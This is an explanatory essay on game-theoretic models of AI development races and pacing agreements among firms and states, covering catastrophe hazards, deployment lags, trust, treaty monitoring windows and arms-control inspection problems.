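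Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms could not sustain a voluntary agreement to limit automation, because automating is each firm's best choice regardless of what the others do, rivals can't observe it, it is hard to undo, and there are many firms.

The first of these reasons holds only if the firms play once, since racing also dominates in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they face the same choice every year and use grim trigger to sustain the jointly best rate, with the one-shot rate as the punishment. Let d be the gap between the two rates. Under the model's profit formula, a firm that breaks the agreement gains kd²/2 per job that year and loses the same amount per job in every later year. In the example, d is 0.3, and the gain and each year's loss both equal 4.5% of the firm's original wage bill.

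Because the gain and the yearly loss are equal, the critical discount factor is 1/2, as in the running example. It is the same for any number of firms and any values of s, ℓ and k, as long as both rates lie between 0 and 100%. Less patient firms could agree on a smaller cut in automation, up to a fraction 2δ of the full cut. At δ = 1/4, they could make half the full cut and automate 50% of their jobs.

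If all jobs are equally easy to automate (k = 0), firms automate either everything or nothing. The threshold is then (s − ℓ/N)/(ℓ − ℓ/N), provided that s is between ℓ/N and ℓ. With s at 80% of ℓ, the threshold is 0.6 for two firms and 0.78 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.8 for any number of firms. But if AI is cheap enough that s exceeds ℓ, as in the numerical example, full automation also maximises the firms' joint profit. The firms then have no reason to restrain each other, although their workers still lose.

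The objection about observation is much stronger. Adding firms undermines the agreement mainly by making breaches harder to detect. In the example with seven firms, a single breach lowers each rival's revenue by 1.5% of its original wage bill. With 70 firms, the loss is below 0.2%, which rivals could hardly distinguish from ordinary changes in demand.

Irreversibility matters less than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest. Punishment can't undo a breach, as they point out, but the threat of punishment only has to make the breach unprofitable. Irreversibility does more harm after a false alarm, or if the first firm to automate wins customers and keeps them after the others catch up.

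Firms also need a reason to join an agreement. If only four of the seven firms cooperate, those four do best by automating 50% of their jobs. Each member then gains about 1.1% of its original wage bill compared with no agreement, but each outsider gains 3%. Every firm would therefore rather stay out and let others form the group, unless the group wouldn't form without it. Such an agreement might also be illegal in the European Union, whose ban on cartels expressly covers agreements that limit investment or technical development.

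Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount that automating it costs rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 30% of the wage in the example. Each firm would then choose the jointly best rate of automation on its own, however impatient it was. The government would still have to observe automation, but it can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals never see. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not slow the race. The income adds the same amount to every payoff and the tax multiplies every payoff by the same factor, so neither changes a firm's best choice or the critical discount factor.

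If only one country taxed automation, the tax could push automation abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore suggest that governments coordinate their taxes or adjust for tax differences at the border, as some do with carbon.

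## AI races in which a disaster would ruin every firm

A firm that automates too fast loses some profit but stays in business, whereas a disaster in a race to build powerful AI could put every competitor out of business at once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

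### When the rival will race regardless

A shared danger doesn't automatically make firms careful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assigns a payoff of 1 to winning, −1 to losing and −9 to a catastrophe. If the winner has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI and the rival is certain to race, a player who pauses gets 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−9) = −2.6. A player who races has an even chance of winning and does better, with 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.8.

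Both results are worse than the 0 each firm would get if neither raced, but racing is still the better reply. The catastrophe subtracts 1.8 from both results, so it cancels out when they are compared, and making it ten times worse would not change the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this cancellation as the basis for a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It concludes that the fear of coming second will dominate and lead to an arms race.

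The catastrophe cancels out only because the rival races whatever the player does. The player's restraint reduces the danger if it leads the rival to hold back too.

### A race against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can respond to each other at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research raises the maximum safe capability by g per unit of time, where g is between 0 and 1.

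There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below this safety line. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs at a hazard rate λ (lambda), which may rise as that firm moves further above the line. The other firm's capability doesn't affect the risk.

A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns a profit of e^(αA − βB) per unit of time. Its profit grows at a rate of α times its own development speed minus β times the rival's, where α is larger than β. Development costs nothing, so only the fear of disaster can make a firm slow down. Pacing means developing at speed g, exactly along the safety line.

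The examples below use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. With these values, two racing firms multiply their profits by about 2.7 per unit of time, and two pacing firms by about 1.65. The discount rate r is 3, so a profit one unit of time from now is worth only 5% as much as the same profit today. This discounting is heavy, but r must exceed α − β in this model, because otherwise growing profits could be worth an infinite amount.

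### Low, medium and high risk

A firm that races instead of pacing develops faster by 1 − g = 0.5, which adds α(1 − g) = 1 to the growth rate of its profit. If the rival speeds up too, the firm's profit growth rate falls by β(1 − g) = 0.5. The hazard counteracts the gain from racing by lowering the growth rate of expected profit. A constant hazard of 0.8, for example, lowers it by 0.8.

Joint racing therefore beats joint pacing if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5. A firm that could race alone would gain by doing so if λ is below (1 − g)α, which is 1. These two thresholds divide the model into three regions. The table shows what each firm gets, per unit of its current profit, when both start level on the safety line.

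| Constant hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The results apply to equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the safety line, not on how the firms reached those capabilities.

When the hazard is below 0.5, no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing. A firm that races from a level start sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same risk whether or not its rival races. In the example, racing gives the firm at least 0.43, and more if the rival is slower, so it won't accept the 0.40 it would get from permanent pacing.

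Firms that care only about expected profit would tolerate a high risk of ruin for the sake of faster growth. They would race at any hazard below 0.5, the level at which racing brings a 39% chance of ruin within one unit of time.

At a hazard between 0.5 and 1, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a firm on the safety line leads its rival by 0.1. If the leader races at once, its payoff is about 0.345. If it slows down and the rival catches up and then paces too, its payoff under their formulas is 0.370, but if the rival catches up and keeps racing, its payoff is only 0.340. As in a stag hunt, the leader does better by slowing down only if the rival then cooperates.

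When the hazard is above 1, permanent racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. The leading firm controls the risk for both firms, and it benefits from slowing down for a while even if the follower keeps racing, because the lead it gives up is worth less than the disaster risk it avoids.

### Rising risks, patience and a late start

In practice, the danger may grow as capability moves further beyond what is safe. Fudenberg and Koh summarize such a rising risk by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give permanent racing from the safety line the same low value. They compare the effective hazard with the same cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.

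The effective hazard depends on how patient the firms are. When the risk rises during a race, it is highest near the end, and impatient firms give little weight to late dangers. The table applies the formula to the rising risk in the small-lead example, where the hazard grows by about 3.2 per unit of time while the firms race.

| Discount rate r | Effective hazard | Region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing only |
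| 3 | 0.90 | Both |
| 7 | 0.47 | Racing only |

Patience can make a breach more attractive in a race for a permanent prize, but here it favours restraint because the disaster is permanent. If the hazard is constant above the safety line, patience doesn't change the conditions under which firms show restraint, because early and late racing are equally dangerous.

Faster safety research favours pacing too, because a pacing firm then gives up less growth. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a constant hazard of 0.3 moves from the racing region to the pacing region. But if the hazard rises gently enough in proportion to the distance from the line, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

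Whether firms keep pace with the safety line also depends on where they start. Firms already above the line have to pause until it catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.8, waiting is worthwhile for two firms that are level with each other only if it takes less than about 0.1 units of time. Otherwise they do better to race on, even though they would have kept pace with the line if they had started on it.

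A greater danger helps only up to a point. With r = 3, the longest worthwhile wait peaks at about 0.34 units, when the hazard is near 5, and then shortens because the firms are less likely to survive the wait.

### When a threat to race supports pacing

Pacing in this model doesn't require a lasting punishment. In the plan Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. A firm that breaks away from the safety line gains a lead, but its rival will then try to close the gap.

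They also show when grim trigger works. Under this strategy, both firms pace until either leaves the safety line, and then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the strategy sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. With the profits above, this preference requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5, as before.

In the running example, cooperation also required a minimum discount factor, because a firm that raced alone earned high payoffs for a full round before its rival reacted. Here the rival sees the breach and speeds up at once, so the firm that breaches gains no head start.

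The result for grim trigger also holds for a wider range of profit functions, provided the firms prefer pacing at every level of capability they will reach. If both can foresee a point where racing will be more profitable, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.

Threats can also support arrangements that are better for the firms than pacing but riskier, so the best equilibrium for the firms is not always the safest. If the firms are patient enough that r + λ is below α, they can take turns developing at full speed, under the threat of permanent racing if either breaks the pattern. With α = 2 and β = 1, for instance, this is possible at r = 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6. Both firms earn more than they would from pacing, but they spend time above the safety line.

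### Progress that rivals cannot see yet

AI companies often have stronger systems than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model with a deployment lag L. A new capability becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after L units of time.

The lag matters only in the middle of the three regions, where the effective hazard is at least 0.5 but below 1. Below 0.5, pacing fails at any lag. At 1 or above, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, since a firm wouldn't want to race alone even if nobody ever found out.

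When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, a firm that secretly accelerates benefits until its rival finds out and races too. With a hazard of 0.8, a firm racing alone gains 1 in growth and loses 0.8 to the hazard, so it is 0.2 better off than under pacing. Once the rival races too, the gain in growth falls to 0.5 and the firm is 0.3 worse off than under pacing. The early advantage matters more the longer the rival takes to find out, and the firm also keeps the lead it built in secret.

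For a constant hazard, the value of a secret acceleration in their formula becomes

(1 − e^(−uL))/u + e^(−uL)/v,

where u = r − α + βg + λ and v = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers the time before the rival finds out, and the second covers the race that follows. In the example, u = 2.3 and v = 2.8. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The longest lag that pacing survives, L*, is the one at which the two values are equal:

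(1 − e^(−2.3L\*))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L\*)/2.8 = 0.4.

This gives e^(−2.3L\*) = 0.448, so L\* ≈ 0.35. Accelerating would be worth only 0.386 at a lag of 0.2, but 0.410 at a lag of 0.5. A firm that races in secret for 0.35 units of time gets ahead by about 0.17 units of capability. In the race that follows, its profits are 19% higher than if both firms had started level.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives (L*) |
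|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

If one unit of time is a year, a lag of 0.35 is about four months. But this limit depends on patience, although the three regions do not when the hazard is constant. At a hazard of 0.8, L* rises to 0.82 if r is 1.5 and falls to 0.16 if r is 6.

Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests AI models, inside the company. Rivals would then learn of an acceleration sooner.

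Openness doesn't guarantee pacing, however, because joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high. A firm that is level with a rival who will race regardless can't reduce the danger by slowing down, so it races too. But a Nash equilibrium doesn't require the rival's plan to be credible, and the rival might not keep racing if it took the lead.

### When stopping is final

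In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops developing can never start again. Their August 2026 revision justifies this by the cost of rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisation. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop. The danger comes only from development, so it disappears once both have stopped. They then keep earning profits from the technology they have.

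If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they develop the technology in any equilibrium. The limit is the point at which the risk of going further outweighs the gain, even for a firm that expects its rival to stand still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Every equilibrium also reaches at least the point at which a monopolist would stop, because a firm left alone in the race would carry on at least that far.

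The ceiling can still be far beyond what the firms would choose together. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Advancing together raises both firms' profits at a rate of 0.3, but a firm that moves ahead of an equal rival raises its own profit at a rate of 0.8, because it also takes part of the rival's share. Their formulas give the following stopping points:

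| Stopping point | Time | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Monopolist | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this kind of contest, the firms go all the way to the ceiling. They can't agree to stop at 1.0 because each would continue once the other had stopped, and the firm that had stopped could not restart to punish it. If stopping were reversible, the threat to resume could support an early stop, but it could also support a race beyond the ceiling.

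### A stop that the rival notices late

Suppose now that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. News arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Fudenberg and Koh analyse this case with a constant hazard λ larger than α, so that each firm would stop if it knew that its rival had stopped.

While both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, and the value of racing forever is

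1/(r + λ − α + β)

per unit of current profit. A firm that stops first no longer grows. The rival's progress erodes its profit at a rate β, and the hazard continues until the rival notices and stops too. The value of stopping first is therefore

(1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β).

Setting the two values equal gives the threshold

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β).

If news travels more slowly than this, racing forever is an equilibrium and ends in disaster with certainty. Their example has r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so ω̄ = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15. (These numbers break the paper's own condition that r exceed α − β, but the payoffs remain finite because the hazard outweighs the growth of profits.)

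At this threshold, the rival takes 15 units of time on average to notice the stop, while a disaster would arrive after one unit on average, so the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before a disaster. Stopping first is still as good as racing, because a safe future is worth 10 and racing is worth only 1.18. Less patient firms need to notice a stop much sooner. At r = 1, the threshold is ten times as high, so the average delay can be at most 1.5 units.

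Above the threshold, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may wait too long. Each wants the other to stop first, because the first to stop loses ground until its rival learns of it. Economists call this a war of attrition. Faster news reduces this loss but leaves the shared danger of waiting unchanged. Under some further conditions, the technology's overshoot past the ceiling therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

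### Doubts about whether the rival would ever stop

In a race with a known last round, a small chance that the rival is a committed cooperator can keep both sides cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh study the opposite possibility, that the rival is a firm that never stops, whatever the risk. They call each firm's confidence that the other is rational "trust", or "perceived rationality" in the August revision of their paper.

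Two rational firms can coordinate either by both stopping at an agreed moment or by one stopping first and the other following when it notices. Either way, a firm risks stopping when its rival never will. In the example, stopping alone is worth 0.74 to the firm, compared with 1.18 from racing.

A firm that is supposed to stop at the agreed moment may prefer to wait until it sees that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for each other, neither stops. Faster detection makes waiting more attractive, because the firm doesn't have to race for long before it gets confirmation.

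Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. The table shows how likely it must be that the rival is rational for each approach to work.

| Detection rate ω | Average delay | Needed to stop together | Needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 7% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18% | 8% |

When detection is slow, as in the first two rows, the two requirements create three zones of trust:

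- Below the trust needed to stop together, every equilibrium races to ruin.
- Between the two levels, the firms may stop at once or race forever, and both are equilibria.
- Above the trust needed to stop first, endless racing becomes less likely the more the firms trust each other. If the odds that a rival is rational double, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever falls to a quarter.

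Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. At a detection rate of 0.3, the firms can stop together. Above about 0.43, each firm would rather wait for confirmation, so they can no longer stop together and racing is the only outcome. Once the rate reaches about 1.79, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring therefore ends cooperation at first, then restores it in another form.

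At this level of trust, the restored cooperation is weak. With a detection rate of 2, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 90%, and even with immediate detection it could be as high as 30%. If each firm thought its rival had a 50% chance of being rational, the chance of racing forever at a detection rate of 2 would be below 1%.

In the example, this reversal happens only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. With less trust, the firms can never stop together. With more, stopping first becomes worthwhile while the firms can still stop together. The case for slower monitoring is therefore narrow, and it doesn't apply to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. In that paper, firms need to detect a rival that has sped up, while here they need to confirm that a rival has stopped.

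The low levels of trust in the table also depend on patience. With immediate detection, a firm in the example will stop first if it sees at least about a 5% chance that the rival is rational. At r = 1, that chance would have to be at least 23%.

### More firms, and choices made only once

Both models have only two firms. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more firms, as long as each sees at once when another stops. But trust becomes harder with more firms, because the danger remains if even one never stops. A firm with four rivals would have to think each is 54% likely to be rational in order to believe there is an 8.3% chance that all four are rational.

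*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among any number of firms, but each firm decides only once. It divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster if it wins. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster.

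Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they expect to lose from reaching it and race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that if other firms are racing, a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stays out, so that firm may as well try to win. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the firm's decision, as it does in the example where the rival is certain to race.

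The number of firms also determines whether limits on resources such as computing power make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom on arrival in a small market, because firms spend some of those resources on safety, but raises that risk in a market above the critical size. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are only a few firms.

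In this model, firms can't watch each other and respond, so a firm that wants its rivals to slow down has to commit in advance to putting less into speed. If its commitment is credible, the others put less into speed too, and all of them may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this helps explain why some AI companies call for regulation, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals' ability to see what a firm does and respond can partly replace commitment, provided the risk is high enough and they find out quickly enough.

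### What the firms know and care about

All the results in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* count only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. A more serious problem is that some disasters might hurt only the public. Suppose the hazard is 0.8, but only half of all disasters would ruin the firms. The firms then respond to a hazard of 0.4, which is in the racing region.

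The firms must also agree on the risk. If one believes the hazard is 0.8 and the other believes it is 0.4, the sceptic expects more from racing than from pacing, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. The worried firm must then choose its speed against a rival that will race regardless. One sceptic is enough to prevent pacing, just as one impatient player can break an equal arrangement in a repeated game.

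Even if the firms agree on the size of the risk, they also need to know where the safety line is. In the model, both firms can see the line and stay exactly on it. A firm that wrongly thinks it is below the line would create danger without intending to, and its rival might take this for a deliberate breach.

Fudenberg and Koh's treatment of hidden progress also assumes that an AI model used only inside a company creates no risk until it is deployed, yet the METR report they cite is about risks from the internal use of AI agents. Neither firm can win permanently in their analysis, though the chance of a decisive lead would give both a further reason to break away.

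The conclusions of *Racing to Ruin* depend heavily on whether the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that stays at the level it has reached. Stopping then only prevents a further increase, so a severe but constant hazard no longer gives firms a reason to stop. In the example with a ceiling at 3.5, the ceiling would disappear. A uniformly higher hazard would even prolong the race, because firms that already expect to be ruined have less to protect.

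## Pacing agreements between states: the shrinking time to respond

A government can force its own AI companies to slow down, but nobody can force two rival states to do so. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official interviewed there, thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma in which none wants to slow down alone. Investors also reward speed. AI shares fell after the September calls, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

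A common objection to one country slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued in September that the United States and China should work together to gain time. The essay *America First* instead considers whether the United States could slow down without a deal, since no other country can produce a frontier model.

### Pausing alone or together

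Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compares these options in a scenario with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so its contribution shrinks as the follower gets closer. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

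If both states race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. A deal adds little in the first year, but it allows a longer pause, and after 24 months of joint pause the risk is 7%.

These figures assume that the first country to complete its development also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening against its program. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

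Slowing down unilaterally can increase the total risk. If the leader slows just enough to keep its own monthly risk below a ceiling, the total risk rises from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, so the follower can catch up, with equally powerful systems but less safety research.

### The price of deterring a secret advance

For the joint pause, Gan sets up a game in which both states stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. Each values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4. They share control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. Development costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. With the letters of the running example, the payoffs are:

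| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances alone (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (P) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states advance.

Suppose inspectors discover a secret advance at a rate of m per month. If they do so within the response window w, the other state restarts its program and both get the race payoff of 1. Otherwise the violator gets 3.2. The violator escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

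1 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate the inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a violation, and they would catch only 32% of violators in time. This is enough to deter violations because a violator gains 0.7 by succeeding but loses 1.5 if caught.

Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m. The pause is worth 1.5 more than the race to each state, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

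Governments may want more than deterrence, since at the lowest m that deters breakouts, 68% of attempts would still succeed. Cutting this share to 10% would require an m of 0.19 at the start of the pause, more than three times the level either state would pay for.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither side's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both sides keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. The later a follower starts to cheat, the faster it can close the gap.

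| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more monitoring. By month 24, monitoring would leave each state with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1 it gets from racing, so both would refuse it. The states would agree to continue only until month 18.9, when the window reaches its minimum length of 6.9 months.

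A fixed standard for inspections fails for the same reason. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation are fast enough at the start of the pause. But if the follower starts to cheat in month 12, it catches up in 8.6 months, before the inspectors find the violation.

Gan's test is meant for proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. The 60-month pause would be more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's example.

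### What moves the date

The date depends heavily on the inputs. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
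| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

With cheap monitoring, cooperation is possible for as long as the game applies. After month 31.8, the pause is due to end before a cheating follower could catch up.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this. In Gan's simulation, this arrangement cuts the catastrophe risk of a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Both states will then pay more for monitoring, and cheating is less tempting, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both benefit from sharing advances in AI testing and safety, and that such advances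 may well come from China.

Giving the leader a larger share of control shortens the agreement because the follower then gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. It makes up a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

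If the rivals are equally advanced, any secret progress immediately puts the violator ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if it equals six months, cooperation can't start.

In this model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also froze both sides' stock of chips would stop it from shrinking.

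### When nobody would dare to restart

The agreement depends on the threat to resume development after discovering a violation. In the game, the betrayed state would carry out this threat because its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. But restarting turns a one-sided advance into a race, which is more dangerous. If the other inputs stay the same, the state prefers to wait once the risk of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. Like Colin in Aumann's example, it would then back down, and a rival that knows this can cheat openly.

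The race in Gan's underlying scenario carries a risk of 80%, twice the figure in the game. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating at the start of the pause. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

A much safer race doesn't help either. If the risk is only 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the states pay for too little monitoring. The agreement then fails almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

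### How far to trust the date

Gan says the dates depend on the chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. No evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. These choices affect the dates more than they affect the result that more computing power shortens the follower's catch-up time.

Two of Gan's assumptions about the window matter more. The first is that the leader loses decisively if the follower overtakes it while it is paused. Yet in the scenario, even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. The time to respond therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The second assumption is that the leader's own window for a secret advance stays fixed at 12 months. If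 that window shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation can end at month 12.4 instead.

The game covers a single round of decisions, so neither state can reward or punish the other later. A state that starts to cheat cannot stop. Every finding is true, and both states see it. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, while false alarms and private signals could make it harder.

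This calculation treats each review date separately, so it also assumes that a state in month 6 ignores the expected failure in month 18.9. If both states foresaw that failure, the pause would be worth less to them from the start, and cooperation might end sooner, as it does when players know which round is the last.

### When inspections are themselves a threat

In Gan's game, monitoring costs only money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider that cost negligible compared with the cost of arming. In their view, the real obstacle is that inspections can reveal military secrets.

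In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. For a deal to be possible, inspections must reveal enough to deter secret arming, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or to arm itself. If inspections reveal nothing except violations, a deal is always possible, even if cheating is very tempting and the other side responds slowly. With perfect monitoring, the other side learns of a breach at once, so the violator is no better off than it would be without a deal. But if the inspections needed for deterrence also expose too much, no deal is possible.

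Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three cases:

- **Iraq after the Gulf War.** Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubt about its weapons contributed to the 2003 war.
- **The great powers between the world wars.** Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage.
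- **The Cold War.** Most agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. The superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk to their security was mild.

These arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. But the cases mainly show that governments feared inspections, and it is harder to document what would have happened without that fear.

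Several features of AI make the conflict severe. Capabilities are harder to limit when they resemble civilian ones, and data centres serve ordinary customers as well as AI research. An inspector who examines training methods could also bring them back to their own country. In Gan's scenario, faster diffusion shortens the follower's catch-up time, so inspections that leaked the leader's methods would shrink the window they were meant to protect.

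Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). In a simple repeated game, by contrast, leaders who expect to lose office soon have less reason to cooperate.

### What rivals can observe in late 2026

Released models are a poor guide to what a company has developed. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, scored 54.8% and 50.3%. The report covers events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay now seems long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays can be enough to cause pacing between firms to break down.

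Outside reviewers can see more than rivals can. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review and shared a draft of an internal review. METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Because rivals can't see that evidence, they have to trust either the company or the reviewer.

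In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

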